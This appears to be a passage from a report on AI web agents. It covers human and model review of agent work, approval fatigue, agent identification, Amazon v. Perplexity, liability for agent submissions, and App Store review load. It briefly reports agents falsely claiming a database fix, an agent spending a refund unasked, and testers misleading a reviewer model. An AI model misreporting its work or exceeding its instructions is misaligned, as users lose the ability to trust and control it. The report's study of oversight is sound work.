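The most obvious problem is the length of a trace, which participants found overwhelming even with the improved interface. They often checked the parts with clear right answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

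Summaries give reviewers less to read but encourage them to judge the agent's method instead of its result. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price at the last step. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the steps looked reasonable, particularly in the second study. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for independent evidence.

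*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that extra checking does not necessarily help. In the study, 36 people reviewed a coding agent's work. Some of the agent's programs passed the supplied tests despite containing a defect, and participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

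Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. A targeted check produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant did not recognise what it meant. One program for a billing system ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, but repeating the supplied example might not. A developer's search for blank fields in an app listing is also a generic check.

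A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive.

People can also change what they count as a correct result during a task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants add dishes to an order after looking at the menu. In another task, an aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. Reviewers who haven't decided what the answer should be can easily accept the agent's version.

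### Approval fatigue

These reviewers each judged only a handful of results, while the user of a cautious agent may face dozens of approval requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they are approving. The best data on approval fatigue come from coding agents, which ask for permission before running commands on the user's computer.

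Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI uses a second model to review similar requests from its own coding agent, and that model approved 99.1% of them, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to include requests that people should refuse.

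Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the test software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. In the $500 payment example, a reviewer who caught 5% of errors was not worth asking.

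Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a computer command is harder to judge than a request to pay $500. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because these conditions were the same at the beginning and the end.

Poorly designed approval requests add to the problem. Most show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving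 it permits whatever code the file contains.

Users may still be paying attention after they turn on automatic approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned it on more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A harness that learned from a user's past approvals could therefore start allowing actions that the user never considered.

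### Checking the result instead of the trace

The participant with the missing side dish relied on a record the agent had written. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that does the work may also explain and validate it. One remedy is to ignore the agent's account and inspect the result directly, such as the cart, the booking or the saved form.

A program can catch an agent's mistakes very reliably when it has the expected result to check against. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, planted mistakes in correct runs on WorkArena, the ServiceNow benchmark, and on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, then ran the benchmarks' verifiers on the results. The verifiers caught every harmful omission and wrong value in 261 runs. They passed nine runs with a field left out, but those omissions were harmless because the field's default value was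 already correct.

The same verifiers were much worse at detecting actions that nobody had asked for. One AppWorld task was to request money from coworkers for their shares of a dinner. The correct run sent three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, a coworker received a second request, and the verifier still passed the run. When the verifier checked only once, after submission, it passed all 36 WorkArena runs in which an extra field had been filled in.

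Abrich designed these mistakes after reading the verifiers' code, so the numbers don't measure how often agents make them. They do show that a check on the result needs to confirm both that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed. Counting the new payment requests was enough to reject the duplicates without rejecting any correct run. Likewise, someone checking a shopping cart should count the items as well as look for the ones they wanted.

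The agent's own check of the result is weaker evidence. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to repair a database while another program restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had checked by trying one change to the database, which succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed separate checks of the outcome.

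### A second model as reviewer

When no simple program can check a result, a second AI model can review it, and it does not tire after 50 requests. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one for web tasks. It works in four main steps:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the user's request, before seeing what the agent did, so that it cannot fit the criteria to the agent's behaviour.
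2. It finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion.
3. It scores the agent's work against those screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims.
4. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a cart, and decides whether the user would consider the task done.

The reviewer agreed with people's verdicts on 81% of attempts in one set of 140 and 88% in another of 106. It accepted only 1% of the failed attempts in the first set and 8% in the second, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. If an agent succeeded on 80 of 100 tasks, a reviewer with the second set's error rates would flag about 18 of the 20 failures and about 25 of the successes. More than half of its warnings would be false, which could lead users to ignore them.

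The model's objections helped human reviewers. After reading them, people changed 34 of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some may simply have deferred to the model, but one reviewer described errors that anyone could confirm. In one case, an agent looking for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions had set all the right filters, so the reviewer trusted the result, even though a cheaper car was visible in the list.

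Model reviewers vary a great deal in accuracy. An older one, from the WebVoyager benchmark, accepted 45% and 60% of the failed attempts in the same two sets. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a model judging the final state of the screen agreed with people in 87 of 100 cases. In *ARE* (2025), a structured verifier agreed with 98% of 450 human labels, while a model that read only the agent's actions and the criteria accepted attempts too readily. The structured verifier had the correct actions for each task, which a user's own request does not include.

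A model can also review actions before they happen. On the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%). People stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues do not treat this reviewer as a guarantee, and warn that testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

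A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. For example, if one model classifies a "couples calendar" as a dating app, a similar model may well do the same. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions that tell a reviewing model not to repeat the agent's mistake or rely on a weaker check that a wrong answer could also pass.

### Reading the record back from the site

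After an agent submits a form, a program or another model can open the saved record and compare it with what the user wanted. The screen can still be misleading at that point. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) notes that an application shows a rendering of a document, not the document itself, so the paper's harness has the saved file read back from disk.

How well a review works depends on how the reviewer gets the record of the agent's work. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewing models that direct a second agent to click through the site or app after the first has finished. The reviewing model decides what to check and when it has enough evidence. For example, when a task required notes on every slide, finding one slide without notes was enough to establish failure. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the true outcome.

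| Reviewing model | Desktop tasks | Mobile tasks | Hard web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with instructions only | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| VeriCUA, a small model trained for this job | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

The results on web tasks are poor, and training for the job improved them only a little. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, but in this study larger models did no better overall than a small one given the same instructions.

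Reading stored data directly is more dependable where a site allows it. In the WorkArena test, Abrich's program read each saved record through ServiceNow's API and found the extra value in all 36 runs that the verifier had passed. But it had been set up to check that particular field. For an unfamiliar form, it would have to compare every field with its earlier or default value.

A developer could use Apple's API in the same way to compare a listing's description, price and age-rating answers with the ones they approved. This would catch a value that the agent mistyped or the form failed to save. It would not cover the privacy answers, which the API does not include, or show whether an approved answer was true.

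### What only the user knows

Users may still be worth consulting even if they catch only half of an agent's errors, or far fewer, because they know things that no program or second model can find out. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) cites two earlier projects in which human help improved agents' results. Magentic-UI's success rate also rose when a simulated user with extra information took part.

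The correct price in the aquarium task depended on where the family lived. Washington State residents paid a different price, which they had to claim by ticking a box on the aquarium's website. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. On a children's museum's site, which listed every price on one page, it consistently assumed that they were residents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that people may not think to mention such facts beforehand. A second model could check the arithmetic perfectly and still miss a wrong assumption about where the family lives.

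Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about residency. Magentic-UI had asked one about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The remaining ten had the same knowledge but didn't use it. These results support involving users, but not relying on them to inspect finished work.

How an agent's question is worded therefore affects whether people catch its mistakes. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to perform an action. Plans probably need more changes than individual commands do, but users can also compare a plan with what they want. A family can answer "Do you live in Washington State?" in a second, but to answer "Is this total correct?" they would have to repeat the agent's work.

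## May a website refuse an agent, and who answers for what it submits?

A website in the United States can generally block an unwanted agent, but it is less clear whether the site can also sue the agent's developer. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon probably could not use hacking law to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store, but left other claims open. The person who sent an agent is usually responsible for what it submits. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the agent states something false that the person never saw.

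### How a site recognises an agent

A site that wants to refuse agents or set rules for them first has to detect them, and it has four main ways to do so.

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent header | How the visiting software describes itself | Whether the description is true |
| Behaviour and network signals | How closely a visit resembles those of known agents | Whether this particular visitor is an agent |
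| Human-verification challenge | That somebody or something passed a test | Who operates the page afterwards |
| Signed request | That the holder of a particular company's key signed it | Which user sent the agent, and what that user approved |

The user-agent header is a line of text that a browser sends with every request, giving its name and version. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet, Perplexity's browser, sent the same line as Google Chrome. If so, Amazon could not have distinguished the two browsers by the header alone.

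Behaviour and network signals include typing speed, pointer movements and whether a connection comes from a home or a data centre. They produce false alarms because a person who uses assistive software or a company network can look unusual. They detect a cloud browser more reliably than an agent in the user's own Chrome, because that agent shares the user's connection and cookies.

A challenge such as a CAPTCHA tests for a human only at the moment it is solved. Voorhees solved the puzzle on Apple's affiliate dashboard himself, but the agent did everything after that.

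### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent's operator prove its identity with cryptography. It builds on an existing standard for signing web requests. Suppose a company at agent.example runs an agent that wants to open the cart at shop.example. In simplified form, the request might look like this:

```
GET /cart
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
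Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
    keyid="k7";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(a long string of characters):
```

1. Beforehand, the company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
2. When the agent needs the page, the company's software lists what it is about to sign. Here that is the shop's name (`@authority`), the company's address, the key's label, and the times at which the signature begins and expires, 60 seconds apart.
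3. The software computes a signature from that text and the private key, then sends it with the request.
4. The shop, or a security firm that screens its traffic, reads the company's address and fetches the public key.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed part. The shop also rejects an expired signature, and if the request includes a one-time code, it can reject a copy.
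6. The shop now knows whose key signed the request and applies its own policy, which may be to admit the agent, limit it or block it.

The signature covers only the listed parts of the request. In this example, someone who intercepted the request could change `/cart` to another page without invalidating the signature. A signature on a submitted form might likewise not cover the answers. The underlying standard lets the sender include the page address and a digest (a short fingerprint) of the form's contents, which would tie the signature to what the agent sent. Even then, the signature would not show that the user had read the answers or that they were true.

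Signing requests is easiest when the agent runs on its developer's own computers. OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent ran this way and signed its requests. Signing is harder for a browser on the user's computer, because anyone who took the software apart could extract a private key shipped inside it. The developer could sign requests on its servers or issue short-lived keys to each device, but both add work and give the developer more information about the user's browsing.

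### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began over how Perplexity's shopping agent identified itself. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) said it had noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025 and told Perplexity that agents there had to act transparently. According to the letter, Perplexity refused, and it released a new version within 24 hours of Amazon's attempt to block the agent. Amazon sued in November, arguing that trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" was still trespass, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported. Perplexity called the legal threat bullying.

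Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal hacking law, and a similar California law. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The dates below come from Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

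| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | District court, Northern District of California | Granted the injunction against Comet's agent |
| By March 17 | Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit | Put the injunction on hold before it took effect |
| August 4 | Ninth Circuit, three judges | Cancelled the injunction and returned the case to the district court |
| September 10 | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's request to reconsider |

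The district judge, Maxine Chesney, found "strong evidence" that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a precedent for treating Amazon's permission as the one that counted. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could withdraw a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

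The appeals court decided that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not address the question of permission. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. To "access" a computer means to enter it, and the statute punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation. The court regarded the agent as a tool that the user used to enter the store. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's browser and sent instructions back, but the court did not think this amounted to entering Amazon's computers.

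The judges also worried that if operating Comet on Amazon amounted to hacking, customers who asked it to buy something might have committed a crime by helping. They applied the rule that courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused. They reached the same result under the California law, which defines access more broadly but still depends on who is responsible for that access.

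Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon had complained of a worse shopping experience, but the judges thought customers who chose to use an agent would blame the agent. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### How far the ruling goes

The ruling does not give agents a right to enter websites, and the court did not order Amazon to let the agent in. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning that it was deciding only what "access" meant in this case, on the evidence before it. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

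The result might also be different for a cloud browser. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so Amazon receives the request from there, whereas a cloud browser opens the page on the developer's computer. A court could still treat the user as the one entering the site, since the user asked for the page, but the developer would be more directly involved and the case would look more like *Power Ventures*. This matters for ChatGPT's cloud browser and for Muse, the Meta agent that gave out Robb's address. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running in Meta's cloud.

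In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users. He compares the case with a 2007 dispute between Ticketmaster and RMG, which, as he reads the facts, gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, so a company can lose even if its customers operate the tool.

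On September 21, Amazon changed its approach, filing an amended complaint that relies on contract law more than hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that, the finding about access may be vulnerable, because the court based that finding on its understanding of what those servers did.

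### Should a site have to admit an agent?

Amazon started blocking Muse the evening before filing the new complaint. Users who sent the agent to shop there saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product, and Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta's launch announcement had described secure storage that lets the agent use a password without seeing it. Both accounts can be true, because the product could store a password without showing it to the agent.

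The argument for admitting agents starts from the user's rights. A customer may compare prices, fill a cart and pay, and may use a browser with a password manager to do it. On this view, an agent is another piece of software that helps customers do what they are already allowed to do, and a site that can ban one tool can also decide how its customers shop. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) supported Perplexity in the appeal, as did a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others (2026).

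Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits only partly, because a delivery app brings the restaurant an order from the app's customer, while Comet places an order in an account the customer already has with Amazon. But the shop does have its own interests. It may have to deal with returns when an agent buys the wrong thing, and screenshots of a customer's account go to a company the shop has no agreement with.

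Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue last year at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue, and agents may largely ignore sponsored products. According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that protecting this revenue was Amazon's real concern, and Amazon denied it. The security concerns could still be valid, but the commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence of them, and the appeals court found that evidence limited.

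Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and wants to be able to exclude them. The first demand is easier to defend. A site can investigate a disputed purchase better if it knows an agent made it, and honest identification by itself burdens the user very little. But identification also makes exclusion easy. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the user-agent string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon block Perplexity's agent. Developers will have little incentive to adopt signed requests if popular sites respond by refusing every agent that signs.

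One compromise would require agents to identify themselves and let websites exclude them only for stated reasons, such as fraud or excessive traffic. That seems reasonable for a dominant marketplace or a government service, but it would be a heavy burden for a small shop, which may not want to explain its choices to every AI company. Neither the CFAA nor the August ruling requires this arrangement.

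### What platforms' terms allow

For now, most of the rules are in each platform's terms of service. The table summarises the terms that five large platforms published between 2024 and 2026. Platforms often revise their terms, so a user should check the current version.

| Platform | Rule on automated use |
|---|---|
| Amazon | AI agents must act transparently, and unauthorised ones break the Conditions of Use |
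| eBay | No automated access without permission, including "buy-for-me" agents and orders placed without human review |
| Facebook | No automated access to data, or collection of it, without permission |
| LinkedIn | No bots or other unauthorised automated methods, including for messages and posts |
| Google | No automated access that goes against machine-readable instructions, such as a robots.txt file |

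Only Amazon and eBay wrote rules with shopping agents in mind. Facebook and LinkedIn wrote theirs mainly to stop data collection and spam, but the wording is broad enough to cover an agent that reads one profile or sends one message for its user. Facebook's rule is awkward for Meta, which restricts automated access to its own service while sending Muse to other companies' sites.

Google's rule is narrower, but it depends on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages search engines and other crawlers should avoid. The file wasn't designed to cover whether an agent in a signed-in account may change a setting or press "Submit".

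Users can break these terms without knowing it, since an agent may open dozens of sites in one task and users don't read every site's terms first. Goldman raises the possibility of Amazon bringing claims against Perplexity's users. Lawsuits against ordinary shoppers seem unlikely, but a site can suspend a user's account. For someone who sells through that account, or a developer whose apps depend on it, a suspension could cost far more than the task was worth.

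### Contracts that an agent makes

Once a site accepts an agent's order, the next question is whether the user has a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, covers the basic case and is in force in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program used to start an action or respond to one without a person's review.

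Under section 14 of UETA, a contract can result when two electronic agents deal with each other, even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. A contract can also result when an electronic agent deals with a person. A web agent ordering a kettle from an automated checkout is an example of the first case. If the user reviews and approves the order, there is less need for section 14 because a person has made the decision.

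The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable. UETA's section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows proof of this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked. A login would be evidence, but it would not settle whether the user had authorised a particular order.

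Under UETA's official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit also called Comet's agent a tool. If the user is the one who accesses the online store, it is hard to argue that somebody else placed the order. But the court was interpreting a hacking law and declined to decide who is responsible for anything else.

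The tool comparison works less well when an agent goes beyond its instructions, like the one that reportedly spent a shopper's refund on a swimsuit. If a human assistant did this, the employer might still be bound by the purchase if the shop reasonably believed the assistant had permission. Software is not a legal agent in that sense, so a court would have to decide how far to apply the rule to it. To the shop, the order looked like any other from a signed-in customer.

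UETA's rule on mistakes has a similar gap. Suppose a person orders 100 kettles instead of 10 from an automated checkout that gives no chance to correct the number. They can cancel if they promptly tell the shop, return the kettles and have not benefited from them. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual", and it does not clearly cover one made by the person's agent, though a court might treat the agent's error as the person's own. Most checkouts also show a summary before payment, which may count as a chance to correct the order even if the agent ignored it.

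A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting attributes an automated system's action to the party that uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party may not rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the system's user could not reasonably have expected that action. This exception might cover an order for 100 kettles from a household that had never bought more than one. It probably would not cover an unwanted swimsuit, because nothing about the order would look odd. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

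### When an agent makes a false statement

Electronic-transactions laws allow a submission to be valid but don't guarantee that its contents are true. The consequences of a false attestation depend on the kind of claim. The table gives the usual legal position in the United States, though details vary by state.

| Claim | What the other side generally has to show | Is it a defence that no person knew the statement was false? |
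|---|---|---|
| Breach of warranty | The user promised that the statement was true, and it was false | No |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The user did not take reasonable care | Not if the user should have checked |
| Fraud | The user knew it was false or was reckless about it | Often |
| Criminal false statement | The user knew it was false, and often acted deliberately | Usually |

The first row covers a developer who warrants that an app meets a store's requirements. If an agent wrongly answers that the app has no social features, the developer has broken that promise, whether or not anyone noticed the error.

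Fraud is harder to establish because somebody must have known the answer was false. The trace might show that the agent opened a file containing the social feature and then answered "no". It is unclear whether a court would treat the developer as knowing what the agent had read. A developer who deliberately skipped every check might be reckless, but one who read a convincing summary from the agent probably would not be.

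A Singapore case comes closest to this question. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. It argued that the other side must have known the price was a mistake. Because the program only followed fixed rules, the Court of Appeal looked at what its programmer had known, and it rejected the argument. That approach is difficult to apply to a web agent, because nobody writes its individual decisions in advance and the engineers who trained the model don't know about the user's app.

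Two other rules make it harder to blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a company's own chatbot, so it has limited weight for a customer's agent. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that they did not cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

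The California rule applies to developers as well as users, so a person harmed by an agent's false statement could try to sue both. A user who tried to recover the loss from the developer would first have to contend with the product's terms. Google, for example, holds users responsible for auto browse's mistakes.

When a form requires a signature, UETA recognizes an electronic one only if a person meant to sign. A user who tells an agent to complete and sign a particular declaration has probably shown that intention. The user's intention is much less clear if the agent finds an unexpected box on page seven that reads "I declare that the above is true" and ticks it to continue.

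A record that the user saw the declaration and chose the answer would remove most of that doubt. It would help the site show that the statement was the user's and the user show that the agent had not acted alone. But if the answer was false, it would also make it harder for the user to deny knowing what the agent submitted.

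## How do app stores and other platforms respond to agent-submitted material?

Platforms usually respond to agent-submitted material without knowing an agent submitted it. A form an agent fills in through the user's browser looks much like one the user filled in, and the OurDays guides describe no field for recording who completed the form. Platforms therefore count submissions, and most of the rules they have tightened apply to everyone.

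Most published figures cover material made by AI, which is not necessarily submitted by an agent. A hobbyist may have a coding agent write an app and then submit it by hand, while a programmer who wrote every line may have an agent handle the submission in App Store Connect. Reports about a surge in AI-made apps include only the hobbyist's app. The share of apps made by AI is also a guess. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* describes most of this year's new apps as "seemingly generated by AI", but its data, from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, is a count of new apps and doesn't show how they were made.

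Apple has released more numbers than most platforms. They show how a large review system performs when submitting becomes easy, which helps predict what will happen as agents take over more of the work.

### What Apple's numbers count

News reports have used "apps" and "submissions" almost interchangeably, although one app can produce dozens of submissions. The table separates four widely quoted figures from 2026.

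| Reported in | Figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| April | 84% more than a year earlier | New apps in one quarter |
| June | Well over 1,000 an hour | All submissions |
| July | Almost 560,000 in six months | New apps in the store |
| October | 378,000 a week | All submissions |

The October figure is the most precise. Apple said it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, or 2,250 an hour, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). In a June speech, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, mentioned "well over 1,000 submissions" an hour, according to Mendes's *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that ‘do not add value’* (2026). The two figures are only loosely compatible. Submissions may have grown over the summer, or Cook may have chosen a round number.

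Four days after that report, Burkhardt (2026) wrote in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* that over 1,000 apps were arriving every hour. If those had all been new, developers would have submitted more than four million apps in half a year, but Sensor Tower counted almost 560,000 new apps in the store. Apple would have had to reject about seven in eight, so Cook's figure much more likely included updates.

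Mobilegamer.biz calls the April figure a rise in submissions, but the web address of the original report, in The Information, refers to new apps in a quarter, so the figure belongs with Sensor Tower's count. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that new releases doubled in the first half of the year. That fits an 84% rise in one quarter if growth was speeding up.

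Sensor Tower's count works out at about 21,500 new apps a week, roughly one for every 18 submissions in Apple's October figure. The ratio is approximate because the two figures cover different periods. The other 17 submissions would mostly be updates, rejected apps and second attempts. Submissions are therefore the better measure of reviewers' workload, while new releases give a better idea of how many people are making apps.

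Apple's App Store was nearly this busy in 2016, when developers added a record 890,000 apps. The annual number fell to around 420,000 in 2022, then recovered to about 600,000 in 2025. At the current pace, TechSpot expects more than a million in 2026. It attributes the earlier boom to professional developers and the current one mainly to people with little or no coding experience. Apple is reviewing far more apps, although downloads have risen by only 2% this year.

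### An average of 1.5 days and a wait of weeks

Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that reviews took 1.5 days on average, and 14 hours for minor updates. It said some new apps take longer because they need extra scrutiny. In July it had denied that reviews were slowing down, telling the New York Times that it approved 90% of apps within 48 hours.

Several small and mid-sized game studios gave Mobilegamer.biz a different account, saying that their approval times had grown from a day or two to several weeks in some cases. One studio had five apps that had been waiting for over a week, all of which Google Play had approved within 24 hours. Another often waited three to five days even after asking for an expedited review. The studios spoke anonymously to protect their relationship with Apple. Their accounts do not show how common long waits are, because studios with a grievance are more likely to talk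 to a reporter.

Developers outside gaming have described similar waits under their own names. Birchler (2026) reports in *App review needs a reboot* that his reviews take from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks. Wiseday's *Apple won't let me show my app*, by the maker of a planning app, mentions delays of a week or more even for X, one of the world's most used apps. Wiseday's own update took three days.

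Apple and the developers could both be right. Suppose nine in ten submissions take 18 hours each, and the rest take eight and a quarter days. The average is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 8.25 = 1.5 days.

This is also consistent with Apple's July statement about 90% of apps. But the other 10% of the 378,000 weekly submissions is 37,800, enough to produce many justified complaints on a developer forum.

New apps probably make up much of the slow tenth, because Apple reviews updates to existing apps first. For example, if reviewers can check 100 submissions a day and receive 80 updates and 25 new apps, they will review all the updates and 20 of the new apps, leaving five in a backlog. At this rate, 150 new apps will be waiting after 30 days. A developer who then submits a new app will wait more than a week, while updates still go through on the same day. One mid-sized studio had noticed no change in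 the reviews of a game that had been on sale for about five years, which fits this pattern. The head of another studio complained about updates too, so some updates seem to be delayed despite their priority.

In its statement, Apple also doesn't specify whether the 1.5 days includes the time before a reviewer opens the app, or whether each new attempt counts as a separate submission. If attempts count separately, an app that Apple rejects three times could add four quick reviews to the average while its developer waits for weeks.

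### Google Play

The same studios said that Google Play's review times had barely changed. The comparison comes from a few companies that publish on both stores, and it doesn't show how Google treats first-time developers.

Google may have kept its review queue short partly by moving the wait to an earlier stage. In late 2023, it began requiring people with new personal developer accounts to test an app with a group of users for 14 days before publishing it, and measures of review time don't include those days. The rule is a nuisance for a serious beginner but a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to publish twenty apps made over a weekend, because an agent can fill in a form much more easily than it can find willing testers. Google exempted company accounts, so established studios could benefit from a shorter queue without running the test.

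### What Apple has changed

Apple told Mobilegamer.biz about four measures for keeping up with submissions. Its statement did not include results for any of them separately.

| Measure | How it helps | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing updates to existing apps first | Fixes reach current users quickly | Developers with a new app |
| More automation | Apple can process more submissions with the same staff | Developers whose apps the software misjudges |
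| Stronger abuse detection | Reviewers see fewer scams and copies | Developers whose honest apps resemble abuse |
| Safeguards against repeated submissions with the same unresolved issues | Reviewers do not have to reject the same app again and again | Developers who believe the rejection was wrong |

The last measure is the most relevant to agents. An agent could read a rejection, reword the description and resubmit the app within minutes, as often as its instructions allow. Each attempt takes the developer almost no effort but requires another review from Apple. A person resubmitting by hand is more likely to stop and fix the problem.

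But a developer sometimes has nothing to fix after a rejection. In *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*, Tsai (2026) quotes Joe Fabisevich, the developer of Plinky. Apple rejected the app because its subscriptions had supposedly not gone through review, even though they had been in the app, unchanged, for over two years. If Fabisevich resubmitted the same version, it would look like a repeated submission with an unresolved issue.

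Some studios also suspected that software had written their rejections. They said that the rejections contained inaccurate conclusions, that reviewers overlooked the test accounts they had supplied, and that Apple treated games as copies because of common mechanics or a similar visual style. Wiseday suspects that reviewers pick a problem from a list and send the standard text. Developers can't easily tell whether a person or a program made the decision, so these complaints are weak evidence about automation. They do show a drawback of speeding up reviews, because a vague rejection often leads to another submission.

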